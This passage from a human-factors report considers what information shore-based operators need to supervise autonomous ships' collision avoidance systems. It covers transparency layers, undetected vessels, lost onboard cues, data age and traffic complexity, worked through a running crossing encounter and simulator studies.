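The sixth step leaves out faults in execution. Suppose the system plans the 30-degree turn, but a steering fault stops the turn after 9 degrees. Own ship is then on the course that leads to a collision with the target, even though the input data, analysis and decision were all correct. To notice the fault, the operator needs to see the ordered course beside the course the ship is actually steering. The panel of current actions could show this, provided its figures come from the ship's compass rather than the command.

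Some items also belong to more than one layer. In the earlier example, where a target's speed was given as 15 knots instead of 10, the wrong figure is part of the analysis, but the radar measurement needed to detect the error is input data. An operator who opened only the analysis layer would see a wrong speed and a wrong clearance that were consistent with each other.

### Sorting by what the operator has to grasp

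Jessie Chen and colleagues developed another scheme in 2014, for people working with military robots. Their situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, usually shortened to SAT, starts from the human side. It takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and sets out what a robot or program (an "agent") has to convey to support each. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe the levels as follows:

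- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers its predictions, the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in all of these.

Endsley's levels build on one another, because a person who has not perceived a ship cannot predict its movements. The SAT levels are independent, so a designer can leave one out. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, cites a remark by Chen and colleagues that operators short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

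The two schemes put the same items from the running encounter in different places.

| Information | Layer by stage of processing | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship will turn 30 degrees to starboard | Decision | 1 |
| This is a crossing, and smaller turns pass too close | Analysis | 2 |
| The turn will pass 1.25 miles astern after 18 minutes | Analysis | 3 |
| The clearance could be smaller if the target is slower than estimated | Analysis, if the designer includes it | 3 |
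| These are the vessels that the system has detected | Input | 1 |

The SAT model puts the predicted clearance in level 3, separate from the reasons for the plan. The four-stage model groups it with the many other products of the analysis, so the minimal display omits it. A display based on Chen and colleagues' model would show a hurried operator levels 1 and 3: "30 degrees to starboard, passes 1.25 miles astern in 18 minutes". This is a better minimum than the decision layer alone, and it adds only a few words. Participants in Madsen and colleagues' simulator study also preferred the layers that helped them predict.

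The last row of the table is based on how Chen's group applied the model to a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants in a simulation watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. The simplest version of the display, for level 1, included what the robot perceived in its surroundings. The second version added the main reason for the robot's current action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better with all three levels than with two. The uncertainty markings brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between versions.

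An advantage of the four-stage model is that it follows the path by which an error spreads. If a plan looks wrong, an operator can trace it back from the decision to the analysis and then to the sensor that supplied a bad figure. An operator can't do this with the SAT levels, because level 1 mixes the inputs of the process with its outputs.

Experiments with either scheme have seldom tested the order of the levels. Bhaskara reviews five studies of transparency, mostly with military tasks, in which each higher level typically included the ones below it. In one study, participants who saw the agent's reasoning accepted its good recommendations 87 percent of the time, 11 percentage points more than those who saw only the plan. Adding information about uncertainty raised this to only 89 percent. Because uncertainty was always added after reasoning, these figures don't show what effect it would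 have had without the reasoning. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports an experiment on maritime collision avoidance with 34 navigators, which is discussed in the section on traffic complexity.

Bhaskara's review also covers a study in which participants planning a convoy's route saw that the agent recommended a change because of dense fog. One version also showed how old the fog report was, which is raw data that would belong in the input layer. Bhaskara counts this among the studies in which extra information made performance worse. The researchers who ran it thought the added detail had created ambiguity, because participants had no indication of whether a one-hour-old report was still good enough. The age of an AIS position could easily cause the same difficulty at sea.

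### A boat that the system never detected

The reverse order works least well when the plan looks sound but the fault lies at the beginning of the process. Suppose that a small fibreglass motorboat without AIS is drifting 2.4 miles from own ship, on a bearing of 030. On its northerly course, own ship would pass 1.2 miles from the boat. But the system hasn't detected the boat, and it turns 30 degrees to starboard to avoid the target. The new course of 030 leads straight to the boat, which own ship will reach in 12 minutes.

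If its data had included the boat, the system would have had to turn the ship about 55 degrees to keep to the same one-mile limit. The ship would then have stayed a mile from the boat and 2.6 miles from the target.

The operator is unlikely to notice this on the first two displays. The decision layer shows a ship that has to give way making a substantial turn to starboard, as a good navigator would expect. In the analysis layer, the target is red and the predicted clearance of 1.25 miles is correct. The manoeuvrability indicator extends only 1.2 miles, so it does not reach the boat until the distance has halved, and even then it marks the water as free.

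Øie and colleagues regard this kind of failure as a major concern. If the software misses an object without registering the miss, it raises no alarm, and an operator watching three ships may not see the object either. They add that detection is especially important because avoiding a collision depends on it. If their system instead detected the boat but could not classify it, it would alert the operator, and the order of the layers would hardly matter.

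The input layer can help an operator notice a boat that the system has failed to detect, but only if a sensor picked it up. Otherwise, no screen will show the boat. The software may fail to recognise a boat that a sensor has picked up, for example by classifying a weak radar echo as a wave. The echo is still on the radar picture, and the boat may be visible on video too. With the input layer on, every detected vessel has a green circle, so the operator can tell from the missing circle that the system hasn't detected the boat. The operator can't tell this with the layer off, because harmless vessels that the system has detected have no circle either.

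The argument for the reverse order depends on operators opening deeper layers when they need to. They will probably do so if a plan surprises them, such as a turn to port or a turn that is obviously too small. But if the system misses a boat, nothing surprises the operator, who then has no reason to open the layer that could reveal the error. Experience with reliable automation makes this problem worse. Chen and colleagues report that when RoboLeader, a program that directed a team of robots, had a high level of autonomy, its operators became complacent.

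One solution is to move the green circles into the decision layer and leave the rest of the input data where it is. An operator with three ships and four targets near each would have 12 circles on the screens, a modest addition. This breaks the strict order of the stages, but it matches Chen's robot display, in which even the simplest version showed what the robot had perceived. Van de Merwe warns in the talk that transparency information can get lost in the noise, and this might happen to the circles in a crowded harbour. The risk seems worth taking in open water.

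Nobody has shown that operators would notice a missing circle. The experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues did not cover this case, because its traffic situations excluded technical failures and never put own ship in direct conflict with more than one vessel at a time. Those limits were reasonable for a first test.

Øie and colleagues emphasize the sensors more. They recommend several independent detection systems, and want designers to choose the combination partly for how well it helps a person ashore detect objects. The operator relies largely on the same data as the software, so they can correct a missed detection only if a person can interpret some of the data that the software cannot. A thermal camera image would help if a person could make out a small boat in it, but a status light would show only that the camera works.

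## What the bridge tells a navigator and a screen ashore does not

An officer on the bridge learns a lot about the ship and the traffic without reading an instrument. The officer feels the deck lean in a turn, hears the wind get louder, and sees through the window which way another ship is pointing. Researchers call this knowledge ship sense. An operator ashore has only what the ship's sensors measure and the data link carries.

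An operator ashore therefore needs substitutes for some of the lost cues, a way to judge how good and recent the data are, and a way to talk to other ships. These needs arise from the operator's distance from the ship, whatever logic the collision avoidance system uses.

### What each sense is good for

In *Development of International Regulation and Technological Innovation on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Yoshida (2021) asked three masters which senses an officer uses to keep watch. Each had taught cadets on training ships for at least 15 years. They went through 43 pieces of information that an officer has to perceive, such as the ship's position or a target's speed, and linked 41 of them to at least one sense. Sight helped with 39 and balance with 10. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) reports that an earlier study by Yoshida and colleagues also ranked sight first, followed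 by balance, the feeling of heat and cold, sound and smell.

Most of the cues in the table come from the experts' list. The engine cue comes from *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026), a field study of Nordic ferries and remote operations centres with 44 maritime professionals. The last column gives a decision each cue could inform in a crossing like the report's running example.

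| Cue on board | What it tells the officer | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The target's outline and the direction of its bow | Its type and course | Who gives way, and whether the target has started to turn |
| The waves the target makes | Its speed | Whether a planned turn will clear it |
| The target's whistle | Where it is; one short blast means that it is turning to starboard | Whether to expect it to hold its course |
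| Balance | How far own ship is rolling and how fast it is turning | How sharply to turn, and whether the turn has begun |
| The feel and noise of the wind | Wind speed and direction | How much room to allow for drift |
| The colour of the sea | Shallow water | Whether there is room to turn |
| Engine sound and vibration | A fault that may be developing | Whether own ship can carry out the manoeuvre |

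Some of these cues also show a change sooner than instruments do. Radar needs several positions to calculate a target's new course, so an officer watching the target's bow may see a turn begin before the radar shows it.

### What the three masters expected to lose

Yoshida's experts visited a remote control centre at their university. They watched the live view from a berthed training ship and a recording of an earlier demonstration, then rated how badly an operator ashore would lack each piece of information.

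The experts put all six items about targets (location, speed, distance, course, bearing and number) in the worst category, in which an operator would have difficulty being aware of the situation. They gave the same rating to the type of meeting, the type of target and its present manoeuvre. They worried less about rolling and pitching, because an operator can see the scenery move on the screen.

The experts gave these ratings even though the study assumed that data from the ship's navigation equipment, including radar and AIS, reached the centre without delay. They explained that they trust their eyes most and use instruments to confirm what they see, so their ratings partly reflect the loss of a preferred method. But the remote operator also loses an independent check on the instruments. If the system puts the target's speed at 15 knots instead of 10, an officer aboard could eventually notice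 that the target is making too small a wave for that speed.

The experts also based their ratings on an operator navigating one ship with no automation, in coastal waters on a clear day. An operator who supervises rather than navigates may need less of what the experts missed from the bridge.

The study assumed that an operator using the camera view could identify a 150-metre ship only within four miles and a small boat only within one. If the target in the running encounter is a 150-metre ship, it comes within four miles after nearly eight minutes. But the 30-degree turn clears it by a mile only if the turn starts within about three minutes, so an operator who waited to identify the target on video would turn too late. The drifting motorboat that the system failed to detect would be only five minutes away by the time the operator could identify it.

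### Two days in a prototype control centre

Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, put four master mariners and a ship's engineer in the MUNIN project's simulated shore control centre for two days. The operator had six ships to monitor, each with nine information panels that showed a green, yellow or red flag. That made 54 flags to scan, along with a sea chart, a weather chart and a steering display. In one of the five scenarios, a target ship broke the COLREGs and a red flag alerted the operator.

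Afterwards, participants said they missed the feel of the waves and the sound of the engines. They wanted onboard cameras with sound to check the real situation. They complained that they had no sense of urgency and that the alarm left them too little time to react. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks.

In the collision scenario, the operator hoped to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain then had to catch up from shared displays and the operator's account, whereas a captain arriving on a ship's bridge can also look out of the window.

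The flags contributed to the problem because they showed that something was wrong but not how fast it was developing. In the running example, a red flag with 20 minutes left would look the same as one with five minutes left. Man and colleagues recommend alarms that show the trend. They also doubt that alarm limits designed for the bridge suit a shore centre, where the operator has not been following events and needs more time to react.

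Five people with about two hours' preparation cannot show how often such failures would happen, and unfinished software caused some of the difficulty. But in 2026, participants in Man and Persson's study still listed machinery sounds, the ship's motion and the ability to judge angles by eye among the things remote operators lack.

### Replacing a lost cue

A substitute for the feel of the ship only has to support the decisions an officer would base on that feeling. An officer who feels the ship rolling heavily may decide against a sharp turn across the waves. An operator could reach the same decision from a display of the current roll angle beside the largest angle that is safe for the ship and its cargo. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 Norwegian captains and mates, one of whom was also concerned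 about rough weather and raised the prospect of meeting an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres.

The same reasoning applies to other cues. A camera zoomed in on the target would show which way its bow points better than a panorama does. Microphones can pick up its whistle, and software that recognises the signal and displays "turning to starboard" would help an operator who is listening to another ship. A graph of the last hour's engine vibration might reveal a developing fault that a single reading would not.

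An experiment with remotely controlled underwater vehicles suggests that the best substitute for being on the bridge may be a computer-generated view from outside the ship, which no one aboard has. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) compared the view from the vehicle, vibration alerts, and an outside view of this kind. With a half-second delay, participants had more collisions using the vehicle's own view than using either alternative. With a one-second delay, they had the fewest collisions using the outside view. These operators were steering close to obstacles, so the result applies more to docking a ship than to an encounter with another ship six miles away.

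### How good the data are, and how old

The ships in this report's example encounter close at 15.6 knots, or about 8 metres per second. If the picture ashore is 10 seconds old, it shows the target about 80 metres from its true position relative to own ship. That error is 8 percent of the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA), about 1,000 metres.

If all the data are 10 seconds old and neither ship changes course or speed, the predicted CPA is still correct and only the TCPA is wrong, by 10 seconds. Data of different ages do more harm. If own ship's position is current but the target's is 10 seconds old, the target appears about 50 metres too far east, and the predicted CPA is about 40 metres too large.

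An error in the target's speed is far more serious than a delay of a few seconds in the picture, because an extra two knots would reduce the CPA to zero. An operator supervising in open water therefore needs to know where a speed came from, and whether another sensor gives the same speed, more urgently than how old the picture is.

Operators are unlikely to spot bad sensor data unaided. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey of 69 Swedish pilots who used software that predicts a ship's course. The pilots valued the tool but struggled to detect sensor errors, and many had no formal training in it. If experienced pilots find this hard, a display should flag disagreements between sensors automatically, for instance by marking a target whose radar and AIS speeds differ by more than a knot.

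A confidence score such as "Vessel, 60 percent" is hard for an operator to act on. It is more useful to show which sensors detected the vessel, as in "Seen by radar, not by camera", so the operator knows what to check.

The age of a position is also easier for the operator to use if the display marks when the position is too old. A target making 10 knots covers a tenth of a nautical mile in 36 seconds. If that is the largest error the operator can accept, the display could mark the target's position as unreliable after 36 seconds.

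Frozen video is particularly hard to spot in a dangerous encounter, because a ship on a collision course stays at nearly the same bearing. In the first minute of the running encounter, the target's bearing changes by about a quarter of a degree. Yoshida gives the resolution of the 360-degree view as 1,500 by 300 pixels. If the 1,500 pixels cover the circle evenly, the target moves about one pixel in that minute. An operator might notice that the waves have stopped moving, but a warning that no new image has arrived would be much safer.

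How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on the job. In an experiment with mobile robots, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that direct control became slower and less accurate once the delay exceeded 200 to 300 milliseconds. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays beyond about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. In one second, the ships in the running example get 8 metres closer, which hardly matters to someone approving a turn but can matter a great deal beside a quay.

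IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which governments could apply from July 2026, calls for connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, and sensibly sets no single limit for delay. Under the Code, operators should also know the status of the link, which systems they can control, and where control currently lies.

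Man and Persson saw a link drop during a visit to a remote operations centre. In the example encounter, the ships would close by a quarter of a mile during a one-minute outage, and delaying a 30-degree turn by that minute would reduce the clearance by 0.08 miles. The operator therefore needs to know in advance what the ship will do without a link, such as whether it will go ahead with the turn. For short interruptions, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* suggests running a copy of the ship's software ashore.

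Under the MASS Code, when a link weakens without failing, the more important data gets priority, according to a scheme the designers set beforehand. A target's position, course and speed need far less bandwidth than video, so they are an obvious choice to send first. But the operator would then lose the video that might show an error in those figures.

### Calling the other ship

An officer who is unsure what a target will do can call it by VHF radio, using its name from AIS. VHF has a limited range, so an operator in a distant control centre has to speak through the ship's own radio. The MASS Code lists this as something a remote control station should be able to do. The operator also needs to know that the ship has transmitted the call.

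By radio, an operator can learn what the other crew intend to do, which no sensor measures. The target in the running example should hold its course, but its officer may be planning to turn towards a pilot station in 10 minutes. Radar wouldn't show this until the ship turned. However, a call takes time, and it doesn't change which ship has to give way.

Software may answer simple radio questions without the operator, as it does on the hypothetical ships that Øie and colleagues describe. An operator who takes over from such a system needs a record of the messages it has sent. If it has sent the target a message that own ship will turn to starboard, an operator who then turns to port will surprise the target's crew.

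Ships also communicate without radio, through lights, sound signals and the way they move. Participants in Man and Persson's study said that remote operations lack informal interaction with nearby vessels. Saghafian and colleagues report that current autonomous systems cannot adequately interpret the state of other vessels, so the operator cannot leave interpreting them to the software.

### Should the bridge be rebuilt ashore?

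Some designers want operators to feel as if they were on board. Ole Andreas Alsos, who worked on a new workstation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says in Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* that remote operation is "about creating presence". This aim makes sense because a display of selected items can show only what its designers thought to include, while someone looking at the whole scene may notice a yacht race gathering near the route. The same operator may also have to steer the ship.

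The difficulty is the amount of information. Six nautical officers in a MUNIN focus group listed 145 items that a ship should send ashore, according to SINTEF's *Human factors in remote monitoring and control* (2014). Six ships would send 870. One centre that Man and Persson visited already had up to 13 screens per workstation.

Familiar instruments may not help much either. Saghafian and colleagues review a 2018 study in which participants monitored six cargo ships using electronic charts, radar and onboard cameras not adapted for use ashore. Participants became less aware of the situation, decided more slowly and relied too readily on the automation. Yoshida's experts suggest this may be because they use instruments on the bridge to confirm what they see through the window, and an operator ashore has no such view. Man and colleagues had already concluded from their trials that a shore control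 centre should not mimic a bridge.

Operators can also miss problems when a display shows too little. *Advancing maritime technology* reports an experiment in which 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated engine room. One display showed only the most important readings, with the rest a click away, while the other showed everything. The engineers noticed two of the four faults faster and more often with the full display, even though the reduced one always included at least one sign of each fault. For the other two faults, the difference was not significant. A supervisor who has to click to find the radar speed could miss an error in the same way, though the experiment did not test traffic monitoring.

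The evidence therefore favours a display designed for supervision over a copy of the bridge, but not a sparse one. While six ships are sailing in empty water, the operator can do without most of the 870 items. When a ship meets a target, the operator needs immediate access to anything that could expose a mistake in the plan. In the running encounter, this would include a camera pointing at the target, its radar and AIS speeds side by side, the age of both figures, and a radio channel ready for a call. An operator who has to steer the ship directly also needs other information, including the view ahead, the rate of turn and the delay before a command takes effect.

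## How traffic complexity changes the detail needed

In the running encounter, own ship usually has one target to avoid and open water to starboard, so a 30-degree turn is enough. Ships often have less room. When another vessel, a buoy or the coast rules out the obvious turn, the system has to choose a plan that the operator may not expect. The evidence supports the idea that operators need to see more in such traffic for one part of their task, understanding why the system chose its plan.

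### What makes traffic complex

Van de Merwe and colleagues define complexity by how much the surroundings limit own ship's avoiding manoeuvres. Own ship can turn in any direction in a low-complexity situation, while obstacles rule out some manoeuvres in a high-complexity one. They treat traffic density, the number of other ships and objects nearby, as a separate criterion.

Complexity also differs from ambiguity under the COLREGs and from how difficult the operator finds the situation. The table shows these differences through four variations on the encounter used as the report's running example.

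| Change to the running encounter | What increases | Effect on the right plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more ships appear well astern, all sailing away | Density | None |
| Another ship sails parallel to own ship, two miles to starboard | Complexity | The 30-degree turn now passes too close to that ship |
| The target instead comes up from about 22.5 degrees behind own ship's starboard beam | Ambiguity | Depends on whether the target is overtaking or crossing |
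| Two other ships under the same operator raise alarms | Sense of difficulty | None |

The ten ships astern add a lot of data but don't change the right decision, so the operator only needs to be able to tell that they are harmless.

In the ambiguous case, there is only one target and plenty of room, but it is unclear whether the target is overtaking or crossing. If it is overtaking, it must keep clear, but if it is crossing, own ship must give way. The COLREGs require a vessel that is unsure whether it is overtaking to assume that it is, but the operator cannot know what the target's officer has concluded. A label showing which rule the system has applied would help, but a chart of the free water around own ship would not.

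A single ship can unsettle navigators if it seems to ignore the rules. In the simulator study *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, all participants thought the target ship was not following the rules. Their trust was low, and they found it harder to stay aware of the situation. Participants who reported more effort tended to spend less time actively manoeuvring (a correlation of −0.54, only just statistically significant), so how hard a situation feels is a poor guide to how much a navigator has to do in it.

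### Seventy traffic situations

To study complexity, van de Merwe and colleagues needed situations that differed in complexity but were otherwise comparable. A navy-certified navigator with five years' experience created 70 of them in a desktop simulator, half with low complexity and half with high. There were 22 head-on, 24 crossing and 24 overtaking situations.

Each half contained the same mix of variants. Across the whole set, 12 situations posed no risk of collision, 8 made own ship the stand-on vessel, 12 included a target restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, and 12 took place near land. The other 26 were plain examples of the three kinds of meeting.

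The high-complexity half covers quite a wide range of situations. In one overtaking situation, own ship has obstacles on both sides. In one crossing, own ship is the stand-on vessel and the target has little room. In another, own ship has to give way, but a buoy limits the target's options. The two crossings fit the definition only loosely, but including them is sensible because own ship's safety can depend on whether the target can turn.

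Two independent navigators, with five and eight years' experience, then spent a day and a half checking the situations. For each one, they stated whether there was a risk of collision, what kind of meeting it was and what own ship had to do. They also rated its realism, complexity and likelihood on seven-point scales. The team discussed any differences between the navigators' answers and the intended ones, and revised the situations. Two navigators can catch mistakes, but their ratings don't show that most navigators would draw the line between low and high complexity in the same place.

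Because the team allowed only one direct conflict at a time, own ship never had to give way to one ship while standing on for another. No task such as towing restricted its ability to manoeuvre. The situations also left out technical failures, grounding and weather. Many navigators would probably think of these factors if asked to describe a complex situation.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

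In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The researchers used four levels of transparency to vary how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. They measured situation awareness, mental workload and the time the navigators took to understand what the system had decided and planned.

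More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing workload. But participants took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution in time-critical applications. The improvement in awareness is consistent with an earlier review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Nine of those experiments measured awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect.

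High traffic complexity made all three measures worse regardless of transparency, except that more transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness, which here meant understanding the system's reasoning.

A likely explanation is that navigators can often infer the reason for a plan in simple traffic. If a ship is crossing from starboard and own ship turns to pass behind it, the reason is obvious. When an obstacle rules out that turn, the operator has to work out what the obstacle is and why it matters, unless the display shows it.

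Showing more information in complex traffic than in simple traffic is justified if the extra information helps more in complex traffic. Only the level 2 result shows that it does. The general improvement in awareness is an equally good reason to show more in simple traffic. Transparency also did not make up for the extra time operators needed in complex traffic. An operator who reads the system's reasoning in complex traffic is likely to be slower, both because the traffic is harder to understand and because there is more to read.

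The workload result also may not apply to someone watching three ships, because participants interpreted prepared situations with one own ship in each and did not have to keep several ships safe as encounters developed. Information that did not burden them could burden an operator who has to do that.

### A ship that blocks the starboard turn

The experiment doesn't show which items become necessary when traffic gets more complex, but the running encounter can help identify them. Suppose a second ship is two miles off own ship's starboard beam, on the same northerly course and at the same speed of 12 knots. This ship is the parallel target, and the original one is the crossing target.

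If neither ship changes course or speed, the parallel target stays two miles away. The next table shows how close own ship would come to each target if it acted at once, with a limit of one mile and no allowance for the time it needs to turn or slow down.

| Own ship's action | Distance from crossing target (nautical miles) | Distance from parallel target (nautical miles) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
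| Hold course and speed | 0.54, ahead | 2.0 | Too close to the crossing target |
| 30 degrees to starboard | 1.25, astern | 0.52, astern | Too close to the parallel target |
| 60 degrees to starboard | 2.9, astern | 1.0, astern | Only just meets the limit |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.46, astern | 2.0 | Meets the limit |
| 30 degrees to port | 2.4, ahead | 2.0 | Meets the limit but crosses ahead |

The formula for the parallel target is simple because the two ships have the same speed. If own ship turns to starboard by an angle $\theta$, the smallest distance in miles is

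$$\text{CPA} = 2\sin(\theta/2).$$

This reaches one mile only at 60 degrees. Without the parallel target, a turn of about 26 degrees would have been enough.

Suppose the system decides to hold course and slow to 6 knots. The plan is sound but may well surprise a navigator. In a user study reported in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), one experienced officer said that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they absolutely have to. To judge the plan, the operator needs several pieces of information that didn't matter with one target.

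The operator needs to know which ships the system checked its plan against. On own ship's present course, the parallel target is harmless because it never comes closer than two miles. A system that selects targets by their current closest point of approach (CPA) would therefore ignore it and choose the ordinary starboard turn. On the radar display that van de Merwe and colleagues designed, an orange marking shows which ships matter during the avoiding manoeuvre. An operator could do without this marking when there is only one target, but here, its absence from the parallel target would warn the operator that the system may have ignored that ship.

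The operator needs to know why the system rejected the ordinary turn. A message such as "30 degrees to starboard passes 0.52 miles from the parallel target" would be enough. Without it, the operator might think the system had made a mistake and order the turn it had correctly rejected.

The table assumes that own ship slows to 6 knots instantly. If it slows steadily over ten minutes instead, the distance from the crossing target falls from 1.46 miles to 1.03. The operator therefore needs a prediction based on how this ship slows with its present load.

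The operator needs to know how the other ships will respond to each other. The parallel target also has the crossing target on its starboard bow and would pass 0.99 miles astern of it, which its officer may decide is too close. If the parallel target turned 30 degrees to starboard at the same time as own ship, it and own ship would stay two miles apart, and the ordinary turn would be safe after all. If it slowed to 10 knots instead, the same turn would bring own ship within 0.13 miles of it. No sensor can show which the officer intends, so the operator may have to ask by radio.

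The number of pairs of ships that may have to avoid each other grows faster than the number of ships. Two targets form one pair, while four form six. Most pairs won't matter, so the display shouldn't show them all, but the operator needs to see any pair whose next move could disrupt the plan.

The manoeuvrability indicator would again be of little use because it covers only the next six minutes, and six minutes into the 30-degree turn own ship would still be 1.4 miles from the parallel target.

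### Watching traffic as it moves

Operators have to keep up with traffic that changes as they watch it. Madsen and colleagues came closer to these conditions by testing transparency layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to support the different levels of situation awareness. To measure awareness, they used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers usually pause the simulation, hide the displays and ask participants what is happening and what will happen next. A questionnaire about the display would record only participants' opinions of it.

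Participants preferred the layers that supported prediction. In the talk *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) similarly calls the system's projection the most important information. Madsen also lists better performance with transparency layers and better level 3 awareness among the lessons.

This differs from the result with 34 navigators, where transparency offset complexity only at level 2. The two findings need not conflict, because Madsen and colleagues compared layers rather than levels of complexity. In the encounter with the parallel target, the operator needs both to understand why the ordinary turn won't work and to predict what that target will do next.

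Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency towards passive decisions, which is a greater concern in complex traffic. Madsen's talk also lists refraining from intervention when necessary as a lesson, and an operator would be right to leave the slowdown alone. But if the system had overlooked the parallel target and started the 30-degree turn, an operator who stayed passive would let own ship pass half a mile from that target.

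An earlier simulator study by Madsen tested whether the situation itself would make a suggested route understandable. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, saw only the suggested route, drawn as a dotted red line on the electronic chart.

A line showing the planned track would probably be enough for the 30-degree turn with one target. For the slowdown, the line would run straight ahead along own ship's present course, as if the system planned to do nothing. A display can avoid this by marking the planned position every six minutes. The marks are 1.2 miles apart at 12 knots and 0.6 miles apart at 6 knots.

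### More than one conflict at a time

Two studies from 2026 included denser traffic, although neither repeated the experiment with 34 navigators. Jose and colleagues tested explanations that compare the system's plan with alternatives. Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept each plan. Two encounters involved one target. In the third, two ships approached head-on. The fourth was a crossing in which own ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another, a combination that was deliberately left out of the 70 situations.

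All four officers accepted both plans for a single target. Three declined the plan for the two head-on ships, and one declined the plan for the double crossing. The three who declined the head-on plan wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that departed from a COLREGs rule. A fuller account of the system's reasoning would not have given them the information they lacked, because only the other crews had it, as with the parallel target.

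The officers' comments fit the idea that explanations matter more when traffic is complex. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could be useful with several ships and might even shorten reaction times. However, the ratings suggested that explanations made supervision more work, while the larger experiment found no increase in workload with transparency.

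Four participants are too few to support firm conclusions. All four saw the explanations in every encounter, so there was no comparison group to show whether the explanations improved their decisions. They could also pause and rewind the videos, which an operator cannot do with a real ship. Own ship was a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat, and its system had perfect position data for every target. One officer thought the comparisons would be more valuable on a large ship that responds slowly, where a poor choice is harder to undo.

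In their survey of 66 people, Jirak and colleagues compared a clear encounter with a crowded one that added four vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. Respondents' trust in the assistant and ratings of its explanations did not differ significantly between the two. In both, most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, although they leaned slightly more towards changing their minds in the crowded scenario.

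This is weak evidence against showing more in complex traffic. The survey used still images, the assistant was always right, and respondents always saw the clear encounter first. The crowded scenario raised both density and ambiguity, so their separate effects are unknown. Most importantly, respondents rated the explanations, and people can be equally satisfied with two explanations but understand one much less well.

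The content of the explanations may also have mattered. They gave scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced the assistant's decision. In the encounter with the parallel target, an operator could learn from these scores that speed was important, but not that another ship had blocked the starboard turn. An operator in complex traffic needs to know what the obstacle is more than they need additional scores.

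### Who decides that traffic is complex?

If operators need different details in different traffic, something has to trigger the change. Jose and colleagues suggest giving explanations on request. This keeps the screen clear in simple encounters, but it relies on the operator noticing when an encounter has become complex. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that adjusts the content and timing of explanations to an estimate of the operator's state. That could prevent overload, but an operator may be calm because they haven't noticed the parallel target.

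The display could instead open the fuller view automatically when traffic leaves own ship with fewer options. This works only if the system recognises the complexity. If its software has left the parallel target out of the calculation, it will classify the encounter as simple and keep the sparse display when the operator most needs the full one.

A separate check could reduce this risk by comparing the planned track with every vessel the sensors have detected, including those the planning software has dismissed. In this encounter, it would detect that the 30-degree turn passes 0.52 miles from the parallel target, and would open the fuller display with that ship marked.

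An unusual plan could also trigger more detail. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes how workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator cannot understand what the automation is doing. A slowdown where most navigators would turn to starboard could easily have that effect. The display could therefore explain such a plan without being asked, and leave out the reason for an ordinary turn in open water.

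## How the operator's authority changes what must be shown

An operator's authority over a plan also affects what they need to know about it. In the encounter with the parallel target, an operator who has to approve the slowdown has only a few minutes to find out why the software would slow down, which an operator who steers own ship never has to find out.

Five arrangements cover most ways of dividing control between the operator and the collision avoidance system. The table applies them to the running example, in which the system's plan is again to turn 30 degrees to starboard immediately, with a limit of one mile.

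| Arrangement | Operator's decision | Result if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: the operator controls the ship directly | Which course and speed to order, and when | Crosses 0.54 miles ahead |
| Advice: the system suggests a manoeuvre | Whether to carry it out | Crosses 0.54 miles ahead |
| Approval: the system acts once the operator agrees | Whether to allow the turn | Crosses 0.54 miles ahead |
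| Veto: the system acts unless the operator objects | Whether to stop the turn | Passes 1.25 miles astern |
| On call: the system acts, and calls the operator only when it needs help | None until the system calls | Passes 1.25 miles astern |

An operator who overlooks a request to approve a turn leaves own ship on a course that crosses ahead of the target. If the operator has a veto instead, the same lapse does no harm because the ship turns anyway.

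If the plan is faulty, however, a veto is riskier than a requirement for approval. Suppose the system overestimates the target's speed and plans the 9-degree turn. If the operator must approve the plan but overlooks the request, own ship doesn't turn and the half-mile crossing still happens, which is too close but not a collision. If the plan goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, and the operator overlooks it, own ship turns and hits the target. The operator therefore needs to know which arrangement is in force before the details of the plan are much use.

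### Steering

An operator who steers the ship needs the whole traffic picture set out in the task analysis. This operator has no plan to check, but needs to see what a command would lead to before giving it and how the ship is responding afterwards.

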